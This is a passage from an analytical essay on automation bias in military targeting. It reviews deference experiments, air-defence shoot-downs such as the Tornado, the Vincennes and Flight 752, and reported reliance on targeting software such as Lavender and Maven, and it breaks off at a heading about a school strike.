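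To compare the two kinds of error fairly, researchers should measure the share of right answers people abandoned when the machine contradicted them and the share of wrong answers they kept. Dividing the count of each error by the total number of rounds makes aversion look common when participants are good at the task.

Keeping a wrong answer is still not enough to show aversion, because the machine must also be more reliable than the person. Suppose that a person is right with probability *h* and a machine with probability *m*, and that their errors are independent. With only two possible answers, one of them must be right when they disagree. The probability that it is the machine is

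*m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)]

If the person is right 77 percent of the time and the machine 90 percent, the machine is right in about 73 percent of their disagreements, so a person who always keeps their first answer makes many avoidable errors. But if the machine is right only half the time, as in the aircraft experiment, it is right in just 23 percent of disagreements. The best policy for a typical cadet was to ignore the machine, and some of the errors that the paper calls aversion resulted from that policy.

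The participants didn't know this, so a cadet who dismissed a supposedly well-tested algorithm may have been averse to algorithms. To find out, researchers would need to use a machine that is usually better than the participants and show them its record.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. Their participants had to find and kill enemies in a simulated drone operation without harming civilians. The researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths.

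In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A tick on a photograph marked enemies and a wavy line marked civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer, which they could change before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it was fallible, but they didn't know that it disagreed in half of the rounds regardless of who was right.

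In the first experiment, 135 students changed their identification in 58.3 percent of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent on their first answers to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 American adults did the task online. They changed 67.3 percent of the answers that the robot contradicted, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than random guessing.

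Random advice lowers accuracy when people are usually right, because they have more right answers to abandon than wrong ones to correct. In 100 disagreements, the students would have started with about 72 right answers. To end with 54 after 58 changes, they must have abandoned about 38 right answers and corrected about 20 wrong ones. This 18-point loss applies only to rounds in which the robot disagreed. Participants kept nearly all of their answers when it agreed, so the loss across all rounds was about half as large.

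Decisions to kill followed a similar pattern. When the robot disagreed with their first identification, students then made a firing decision contrary to that identification in 61.9 percent of cases, and online participants did so in 66.7 percent. The robot commented again just before this decision, so it had more than one chance to influence them. In both experiments, participants changed an identification from enemy to civilian more readily than from civilian to enemy, so the robot could dissuade them from a strike more easily than it could persuade them to make one. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as evidence that participants took the task seriously.

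A humanlike appearance mattered little. Students deferred about as much to a life-sized robot in the room as to a projection of it. Online, participants changed their answer 68 percent of the time in response to a humanoid robot with a face and gestures, and 65 percent of the time in response to a plain machine that answered in a text box. This makes the results more relevant to targeting software, which usually doesn't look human.

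Belief in the robot's competence mattered more. Participants who rated it as more intelligent deferred to it more often. On average, the online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85, although its advice was random. They never learned which answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that the advice was unreliable. Analysts also have little chance to discover that a machine's advice is unreliable if nobody investigates their strikes.

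But the task may have encouraged participants to defer to the robot. The symbol had disappeared by the time the robot spoke, so they could check its answer only against their memory. Their average confidence in their first answers was about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who kept their answers after a disagreement had been more confident than those who changed them. These results show that people will abandon uncertain memories when a machine contradicts them, but the experiments had no human adviser, so they don't show whether people would resist a person who did the same. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures.

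### Labels on a gunner's screen

An Australian experiment found no detectable effect of machine advice, whether right or wrong. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The trainees played gunners with a remote weapon, protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger approached or walked past the soldiers. They fired by clicking a mouse, and their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

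The clips had correct labels, incorrect labels or no labels. The labels looked like those of object-recognition software, with a box around each item and a word beside it. The researchers varied whether the stranger held a weapon or a harmless device. In one set of clips they also varied whether the stranger wore civilian or military clothing, and in the other whether the stranger was a man or a woman.

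Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they could see for themselves. They also point out that the instructions had warned that labels could be wrong.

The trainees were sometimes wrong to trust their own eyes. In the clips where a stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, they were much less likely to decide correctly when it was a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, which is standard for this kind of analysis, they imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time for the rifle but only about 29 percent for the camera, even in the sharper video, so they usually shot the person with the camera. A correct label reading "camera" could have prevented many of these shootings if the trainees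 had believed it. In the other set of clips, the trainees made few mistakes, so labels could not have helped much.

The labels could have had an effect even though the study found no significant one. With 81 participants, the estimates are imprecise, and some are compatible with labels raising or lowering accuracy by about ten percentage points in close decisions. An effect as large as the one Holbrook and colleagues found would probably have been visible.

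### Is it the machine, or just advice?

In the aircraft experiment, West Point cadets changed their answer almost as often on the advice of a human analyst (6.1 percent) as on the advice of an algorithm (6.5 percent). If people give in to a colleague as readily as to a computer, replacing the computer with a second analyst won't solve the problem.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, found something similar among people who had worked with their adviser for much longer. For three months, 62 American cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The adviser helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. The cadets then faced a moral dilemma with five options, which ranged from saving all the civilians and sacrificing all the soldiers to the reverse. Saving the soldiers would lead to fewer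 deaths overall.

After their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their choice again. Just over half of the 30 returned to their original choice. The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed even a 20-percentage-point difference between robot and human advisers. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so the cadets who changed their minds did not necessarily rely too much on the adviser. Still, the result suggests that cadets can shift quickly on a serious question when an adviser they know changes its recommendation.

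Officers' stated views on AI are a different kind of evidence. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers describe imaginary systems with randomly varied features to measure how each feature affects people's answers. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, he says he varied nine features of military AI, covering how forces used it, the outcomes and who oversaw it.

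The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when a person kept some control and when there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. In *Trust but verify*, a commentary for Brookings, Lushenko (2024) adds that service members generally questioned the merits of working with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal adversary. He argues that the findings contradict the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically.

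The survey results contradict the claim that officers want to defer to AI. But the survey measured officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions, and nobody had to identify a target or reject a recommendation. Skitka's students also had a fairly low opinion of their monitoring aid, and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

People can also speak more favourably of machines than they treat them. In 2002, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published experiments in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid or another person. The students tended to rely on themselves. They expressed more confidence in automated aids than in human ones, yet they were more likely to ignore the automated aid.

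### Why the results differ

| Study | Task and design | Sample | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Identify aircraft, then receive human or AI advice | About 9,000 adults in nine countries | Changed answers, whether better or worse | 23% changed; with AI advice, 16–25% depending on AI background |
| Kahn and colleagues | Same task | 236 cadets and 702 young civilians | Wrong AI advice followed in easier rounds | 8.3% of cadets' rounds with wrong advice, 18.2% of civilians' |
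| Holbrook and colleagues | Remember a symbol, then hear a robot's random verdict | 135 students and 423 online adults | Answers changed after disagreement | 58.3% and 67.3% |
| Dobos and colleagues | Shoot or hold fire with right, wrong or no labels | 81 Australian trainee officers | Correct decisions | No significant effect of labels |
| Tossell and colleagues | Moral dilemma with robot or human advice | 62 American cadets | Changed choices | 49% with a robot, 48% with a human |
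| Lushenko | Judge imaginary AI systems | Officers at US war colleges | Stated trust | Higher with precision, human control and oversight |

The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the experiments by bias, because they measure different things. Two of the experiments can be made more comparable. If half of the advice in the aircraft experiment was right, then half of it contradicted the participant's first answer, regardless of the participant's skill. On that assumption, the published counts imply that in the easier rounds, cadets changed about a fifth of the answers that the algorithm contradicted, and civilians changed a little over a quarter. These rates are still far below the 58 and 67 percent in the robot experiments, so the choice of denominator explains only part of the gap.

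Whether people had good evidence of their own most likely explains the rest. In the robot experiments, the symbol had disappeared and participants were unsure what they remembered. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare visible features with a guide. The Australian trainees could watch the stranger throughout the clip. People seem to rely on a machine most when they have nothing else to consult, which fits Lyell and Coiera's finding that automation bias is more common when checking is hard. An analyst with a clear video may therefore resist a wrong label, while one who sees only a score based on phone records may have no basis for objecting.

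People can see the evidence and still misread it, as the trainees who apparently shot at the camera did. They resisted wrong labels but were no better at accepting correct ones. A commander who saw only that his staff often overruled the software would not know whether they were correcting its errors or making new ones.

The form of the advice may matter too. The label "rifle" describes an object and leaves the decision to the gunner, whereas Holbrook's robot stated whether the people were enemies, repeated its assessment and thanked participants who changed their answers to agree with it. In 2007, Ericka Rovira and colleagues published a study using a simulated targeting task. When the automation was usually reliable, its failures reduced accuracy more if it recommended a decision than if it only organised information. When automation failed more often, both kinds reduced accuracy.

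Participants in both the robot experiment and the Australian label experiment knew that the machine could be wrong, so warnings do not explain the difference between the results. More specific information may help more than a general warning. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this in 2009 with a simulated device that could recognise friendly soldiers by their transponders and reported everyone else as "unknown". An unknown person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately when they were told how reliable the device was. In the aircraft experiment, participants received a description of how the advisers had been tested but no error rate.

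Military training is another possible explanation, since the cadets and trainee officers deferred less than the civilians did. But only the aircraft experiment gave both groups the same task. Nobody has shown whether officers would have resisted the advice of Holbrook's robot, which contradicted people's judgments about something they could no longer see.

### Serving staff, real tempo and missing alerts

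None of these experiments tested people whose job is to choose targets. The cadets and trainees had little or no experience of operations. The war-college officers had more, but they only answered questions about AI. Experienced analysts might be better at recognizing a false match, or they might have become used to accepting the software's matches after years of using it.

The pace was also unrealistic. Participants had seconds to identify each aircraft, but they made only ten identifications and didn't have to review dozens of recommendations in a shift while a commander waited. In Holbrook's experiments, participants could take as long as they liked over the reappearing photograph, so time pressure at that stage can't explain why they deferred to the machine's advice.

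Bad advice was far more common in these experiments than it should be in a system an army chooses to use. People tend to check a machine less when it is rarely wrong, so the experiments may underestimate how often staff would miss a rare error.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns omission errors, which the West Point design could not measure. Holbrook's experiments could not measure them either, because the robot gave a verdict in every round. Some of the Australian clips had no labels, but that is different from a screen on which the trucks are labeled and the ambulance is not.

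A better test would give trained staff a set of proposed strikes and software that marks protected buildings on a map. The researchers would leave a few hospitals and schools unmarked but provide recent images that showed what they were. A second group would review the same strikes and images without the software. The difference in how many protected buildings each group missed would measure the omission errors that the software caused. Skitka made the same kind of comparison in the flight simulator.

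## What happened when air-defence crews misjudged what their systems told them?

Air-defence crews have faced in real operations the kind of choice that the experiments imitate. Their equipment sometimes records what it detected, so investigators can compare the record with what the crew said and did. A Patriot crew involved in a shoot-down in 2003 did believe a system that was wrong, but that description explains little. It is mostly wrong to describe the shoot-down by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988 as the opposite case, in which the crew ignored a system that was right, though it is often presented that way.

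### The Tornado over Kuwait

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. An American Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the second Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the battery's radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, was heading towards the battery. The Patriot crew fired at the Tornado and killed both airmen aboard.

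The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot system classified missiles partly by their flight path and partly by whether they answered an identification signal. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending toward the base met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

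The identification signal also failed. A ground unit sends a coded query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a loss of power. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The board counted the missing code as a contributory factor, although the Tornado would not have replied to that code either if its whole transponder had lost power.

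American investigators emphasised the transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command officials said its failure had caused the misidentification and that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Both agree that a reply would have prevented the launch. But the missing reply only left the Tornado unidentified, and it was classified as a missile because the criteria were broad.

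The crew had about a minute to decide and little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace, and the board thought that seeing it would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

The crew could have waited, and the board found that the system would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had also focused on generic threats rather than on false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. Waiting is dangerous if the missile is real, so a crew needs some idea of how often such a symbol is wrong.

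If friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles, most missile symbols can be false even when the software is rarely wrong, as with the list of suspected fighters in the invented town. A crew that has practised only with real threats would have no reason to suspect this.

### A second jet, eleven days later

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the launch in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, crews kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. That night, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, and the interceptors hit White's jet.

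If this account is right, the order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. The standby rule gave people another chance to intervene, but it protected aircraft only as long as everyone remembered what the system would do next.

The Army had encouraged Patriot crews to rely on automation. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the system's default mode, and that critics faulted the Army's training for emphasising rote drills over judgment. The Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also increased operators' confidence in it. In some of the 2003 incidents, though, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

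John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied the shoot-downs, traced much of the problem to decisions the Army made long before the war. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) and earlier work, he argued that the Army had automated the Patriot's controls without working out what the operators would still need to do, and had then trained them too little to supervise the automated system. On this view, the design could be expected to produce crews that always approve the system's recommendations.

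### What the Aegis system showed

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The *Vincennes*'s combat system, Aegis, combined radar, computers and displays. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and ascending, and that the crew failed to recognise this. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) supports only the claim about the ascent. Identifying the type of aircraft was the crew's job, and Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis "was never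 advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

The crew's information about the airliner also depended on which display they looked at. The system's tracking data showed it climbing steadily and answering with a transponder code in Mode III. This fitted an airliner but did not prove that it was one, because military aircraft can also use Mode III, and American forces had observed Iranian military aircraft doing so.

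A sailor watching a separate device, which displayed transponder replies, saw a Mode II code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. He had selected the airliner on his console, but the area that the device was querying did not move with the aircraft and stayed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

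The third display was the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers. Another crew member labelled the airliner's track "F-14". The screen also showed the aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its real-time altitude. That appeared on a smaller readout, and in practice Rogers left those readouts to his operators.

So the case doesn't fit algorithm aversion, because Aegis gave the crew no advice about the aircraft's identity that they could reject. The error began when someone believed a machine's output too readily. The signal was probably genuine, but he linked it to the wrong aircraft, much as the gunship crew over Kunduz matched a correct description to the wrong compound.

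Two attempts to correct the identification failed. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an officer had a sailor check the published flight schedule. The sailor missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and the airliner had left late. Another officer saw the aircraft climbing, jumped up and said it might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

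### The descent that never happened

In the half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer who coordinated tactical information reported that the aircraft was descending, but Aegis recorded it climbing from 11,230 feet at a range of 16 nautical miles to 12,950 feet at 10 miles. The first missile left the ship at that second reading. Three other crew members also reported a descent, though Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

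The investigators called in Navy medical specialists to explain the discrepancy, and they suggested scenario fulfilment. The crew had good reason to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit the frigate *Stark* the year before, Iranian fighters had flown during a naval battle in April, Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and there were intelligence warnings of trouble over the July 4 weekend. Once the coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings, he expected an attack run and, in the specialists' view, unconsciously distorted the figures to fit that expectation.

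Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, also offered the more ordinary explanation that someone confused range with altitude. When the airliner was 12 miles away, it was at 12,370 feet, so its range in miles and its altitude in thousands of feet were nearly the same number. As it approached, anyone who mistook its range for its altitude in thousands of feet would have concluded that it was descending 1,000 feet per mile, the rate the coordinator reported.

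This match makes the confusion more plausible, but it doesn't rule out scenario fulfilment. A coordinator who thought he was watching an airliner climb away from an airport would have been more likely to notice that the numbers made no sense. The expectation may have done more to keep anyone from catching the error than to cause it.

Some of the evidence for a perceived descent may come from faulty memory. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time of the launch. The aircraft did pass through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell toward the sea. The crew may have sincerely remembered a real altitude as coming earlier than it did, much as the pilots in the simulator recalled cues that had been absent.

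The reports reached Rogers through his senior air-defence officer, who had the true altitude on his console and did not check it. The officer testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them", so the excessive trust here was in colleagues. Rogers, who had known of the aircraft for less than four minutes, trusted this officer because he was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun.

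The American officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Fogarty thought that if Rogers had relied only on the data in the combat system, he might not have fired. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it probably made no difference, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. He also argued that without the F-14 label the crew would have kept the aircraft's first designation, "unidentified assumed hostile", and treated it the same way.

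If Crowe is right, the presumption that an unidentified aircraft was hostile mattered more than any misreading. The Navy continued to teach a similar presumption. In a 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, it warned sailors that identification equipment might be faulty, but also told them to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct reply. Sailors who followed this advice would still fire on a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, even if they distrusted the equipment.

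Another American ship, the frigate *Sides*, was tracking the same airliner from about 18 miles away. Its crew saw the aircraft climb, and two members recalled identifying it as a passenger flight. Their captain judged it no threat, partly because even an F-14 had limited ability to attack ships, so he could make the right decision without first identifying the aircraft. But the *Sides* was not in a gunfight, and the airliner was not heading toward it.

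Experience may also have misled the ships' crews in the Gulf. In the month before the shoot-down, they issued 150 challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew relying on those encounters would expect a suspicious aircraft to be military. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre in a single week, and ten flights from Bandar Abbas were scheduled for the Sunday of the shoot-down. Nearly all airliners were missing from the record of challenges because no ship's crew had found them suspicious.

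The first official account repeated the crew's mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts Fogarty's findings with Crowe's early statements that the aircraft was diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and was outside its normal air corridor. Several witnesses reported a descent, and without the data tapes investigators would have had much less evidence that it never happened.

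### A radar facing the wrong way

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, Iranian air-defence crews around Tehran were expecting retaliation. A Revolutionary Guards unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people on board.

Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign it with north, an error of more than 100 degrees. As a result, an airliner leaving Tehran appeared to be approaching the city from the south-west. The operator tried to report the aircraft to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without permission, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft. A Guards commander said that the operator had mistaken it for a cruise missile.

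This account comes from the Iranian government, whose forces fired the missiles. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence in 2021 that the attack was premeditated, but criticised Iran for failing to support or fully explain its account.

If the account is correct, the radar detected a real aircraft but gave the wrong direction for it because people had set the radar up badly. The operator trusted that direction, which matched the attack he expected. But he had reason to doubt it, because airliners were still leaving the city's main airport and this aircraft was climbing, which would be odd for a cruise missile nearing its target. It is less clear whether he could have recognised it as an airliner in the time he had.

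### The jet from the *Truman*

In December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* from a mission against the Houthis in Yemen. According to The Washington Times (2025), the ship had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile. A second missile from the cruiser narrowly missed another F/A-18 and fell into the sea.

The crew were expecting missiles and had good reason to. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the strike group had entered the Red Sea only seven days earlier and launched its first attack hours before. The Houthis then responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

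But the ship's own side had sent the jets out and knew they would return. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a 152-page Navy investigation that found a quick series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and equipment failures. The Navy's summary, reprinted by Seawaves, also cites a lack of opportunities to train together. These findings point to a failure to share and use information about friendly aircraft, and do not particularly support the idea that the crew trusted a computer too much.

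### How much does "automation bias" explain?

| Case | Was the machine right? | Did the crew follow it? | What did they expect? | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | No, it indicated an anti-radiation missile | Yes | Missile attack | About a minute |
| F/A-18, 2003 | No, it indicated a ballistic missile | Yes, and the launch was automatic | Missile attack | Very little |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The tracking data were right, but one readout was misleading | They followed the misleading readout and misreported the altitude | F-14 attack | Under four minutes |
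| Flight 752, 2020 | No, it gave the wrong direction, by Iran's account | Yes | American retaliation | Under a minute |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Unclear, and some equipment had failed | Unclear | Houthi missiles | Minutes |

One way to test whether automation bias contributed to a shoot-down is to imagine a crew with the same equipment, information and deadline that trusted the machine as much as its accuracy justified. Automation bias helps to explain the shoot-down if that crew would probably have held fire, but not if it would have fired anyway.

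The Tornado case meets this test only in part. Coco (2023) notes in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* that writers often cite it as an example of automation bias. The Patriot crew could have overridden the system, but they had little chance to find other information in a minute. A better-calibrated crew might have waited, but they would have needed training on false alarms and on Iraq's actual weapons. Other operators from the same course would probably have done the same as this crew.

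The term "automation bias" may not apply to the launch itself in the F/A-18 case, because by Scharre's account nobody gave an order to fire. It could apply to the earlier decision to leave the system in automatic mode, but the Army's guidance had made that the default. The organisation had trusted the system too much before the operator did, as with any standing order to rely on an algorithm.

Scenario fulfilment explains more of what happened on the *Vincennes* than automation bias does. It predicts that mistakes will tend to fit the expected attack, and the crew did report an F-14 that was descending, speeding up and turning into position to attack. If the mistakes had been independent, some would probably have made the aircraft look harmless. This evidence is weakened, however, because several reports came from one excited coordinator, and people who heard him may have repeated his mistake.

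Flight 752 comes closest to the combination the ICRC warned about, in which a machine's wrong output matches what its user already expects. But if the launcher had been aligned correctly, the operator would have seen an aircraft flying away from Tehran's airport, and he could have trusted the system just as much without harming anyone.

When the first findings about the *Vincennes* leaked in 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the sailors had misread accurate radar data. The U.S. Department of Defense investigators also recommended changes to the equipment, including an option to show altitude on the large screen and a way to make the transponder query follow the selected aircraft. After the Tornado's loss, the officer who reviewed the British inquiry called for a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a check of each aircraft's transponder after take-off.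 These changes could prevent a shoot-down even if crews trusted their machines and each other as much as before.

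## Have reviewers relied too much on software that proposes targets?

Some reviewers probably have, but almost everything the public knows about this comes from anonymous sources. In the most detailed case, the American bombing of an Iranian school in February 2026, staff reportedly trusted software to catch a mistake that people had made years earlier.

An air-defence system classifies an object that is already on the radar. Targeting software has a larger role because it helps determine which people and buildings a military considers attacking.

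### From raw data to a ranked list

The software begins by combining data. The Maven Smart System, the main American system, combines more than 150 inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. These systems have to match records that concern the same person or place, such as a phone number, a face on a camera and a name in a register. A matching mistake affects every later step. If a man gives his old phone to a cousin and nobody updates the record, the software attributes the cousin's calls and movements to the man.

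The software then classifies or scores what it has found. For images, engineers train a model on pictures in which people have labelled the trucks or launchers, and the model detects similar shapes in new pictures. For people, a model can compare someone's calls, contacts and movements with those of suspected fighters and express the resemblance as a number. Lavender, an Israeli system, used a scale from 1 to 100, according to an account that Fortune (2024) reported but could not verify. A score of 80 on such a scale means an 80 percent chance of being a fighter only if somebody has checked a large group of people with that score and found that about 80 percent of them were fighters.

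Someone must also choose the score above which a person goes on the list. This cut-off works like the response threshold in the shooting game, so lowering it adds both fighters and civilians to the list. Staff then rank the targets and match them with weapons. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can suggest targets and help staff compare ways of hitting them, down to the fuel and munitions required. Maven also uses large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarise documents.

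Israel has used several of these tools in Gaza. IEMed (2025), a yearbook on Mediterranean affairs, describes Gospel as a system for fixed targets such as buildings and Lavender as one for people. According to The Conversation, *+972 Magazine* also reported on a third system, called Where's Daddy?, which monitored people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families. If Lavender marked the wrong man, his family could also be in danger.

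"Maven" can refer to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained computer-vision models on drone video and other imagery, or to the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir, which puts many sources of data on one display and lets staff plan strikes there. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, that Google was the programme's first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests over its role, and Palantir took its place.

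These systems save a great deal of labour. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people using the Maven Smart System performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. But a force that finds targets faster can also attack more of them. The Washington Post, in the version of its report carried by the NZ Herald, found that Israel turned to Gospel to refill its target list and keep up the pace of bombing. Suppose analysts working by hand produce 100 targets, ten of them wrong. If software halves the error rate but triples the list, it produces 300 targets, 15 of them wrong.

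### What Lavender's users described

In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* reported that the Israeli army relied almost completely on the Lavender system during the first weeks of the war. The system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, along with their homes, for possible air strikes. The journalist Yuval Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who, according to Common Dreams, had used AI to generate targets.

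In a passage excerpted by Longreads (2024), Abraham wrote that officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, and that the army did not require them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army reportedly knew that the system made "errors" in about 10 percent of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

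If 10 percent of Lavender's markings were errors, it wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That isn't an estimate of deaths, because some people on the list may never have been attacked, and a strike on a home could kill many people who were not on it. The number depends on what the army counted as an error. If it counted anyone with a loose connection to Hamas as a member, the share of people whom it could not lawfully target would be higher than 10 percent.

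A system can have an error rate of 10 percent and still rarely mark civilians. Gaza had roughly two million people, so 3,700 mistakes would mean that Lavender wrongly marked only about one civilian in 500. The staff who built it might have found this result impressive, but a rate that low still produces thousands of mistakes because there are so many civilians.

The average also hides differences in the error rate across the list. Suppose 20,000 of the 37,000 people had high scores and only 4 percent of those, or 800 people, were misidentified. The other 2,900 errors would then be among the remaining 17,000 people, an error rate of about 17 percent. A reviewer who knew only the average would trust the low-scoring cases too much.

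Reviewing all 37,000 people at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, so ten analysts could finish in less than three eight-hour days. Spending an hour on each person would take 37,000 hours, or 37 days for a hundred analysts working ten hours a day. An army with many analysts could therefore have reviewed each person much more closely, but this would have slowed the bombing considerably.

The reported check, confirming that a target is male, could remove very few of the errors. It would catch a woman whom the system had mistaken for a man, but it provides almost no evidence of whether a man is a fighter.

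### The denial and the dispute over 20 seconds

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that the computer's data was only advisory and that people still made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that it reviewed targets carefully before strikes, according to *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, Sumability's summary of CNN's coverage. But Nover pointed out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed.

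The denial and the officers' account are partly compatible. A system can be advisory under the rules even if its users accept nearly all of its advice. Whether Lavender "identifies terrorists" may depend on whether the phrase means ranking suspects or making the final decision about them.

Kahn and colleagues go further and call the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". They cite a later Washington Post investigation and think the use of Lavender instead reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders would accept. On this view, a commander decided how strong the evidence against a person had to be, and staff applied that standard.

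Yet according to The Jerusalem Post, the same Washington Post investigation found that senior Israeli officers had argued over whether the machines' recommendations received enough scrutiny, so it isn't clear evidence that the reviews were thorough. Units may also have worked differently, or the time spent on each target may have changed during the war. Six people could describe their own experience accurately without knowing how common it was. Records of how long reviewers kept each file open, what they looked at and how often they rejected a target could settle much of the dispute, if Israel kept and released them.

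In both accounts, commanders are responsible for much of what happened. In Abraham's account, officers were allowed to adopt the lists and were not required to examine the underlying intelligence. In Kahn and colleagues' account, commanders chose how much uncertainty to accept. Reviewers who approved wrong targets under such rules may have been following orders rather than showing automation bias. Experts in law and AI warfare who spoke to +972 Magazine also stressed that the destruction in Gaza resulted from human decisions.

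### The school at Minab

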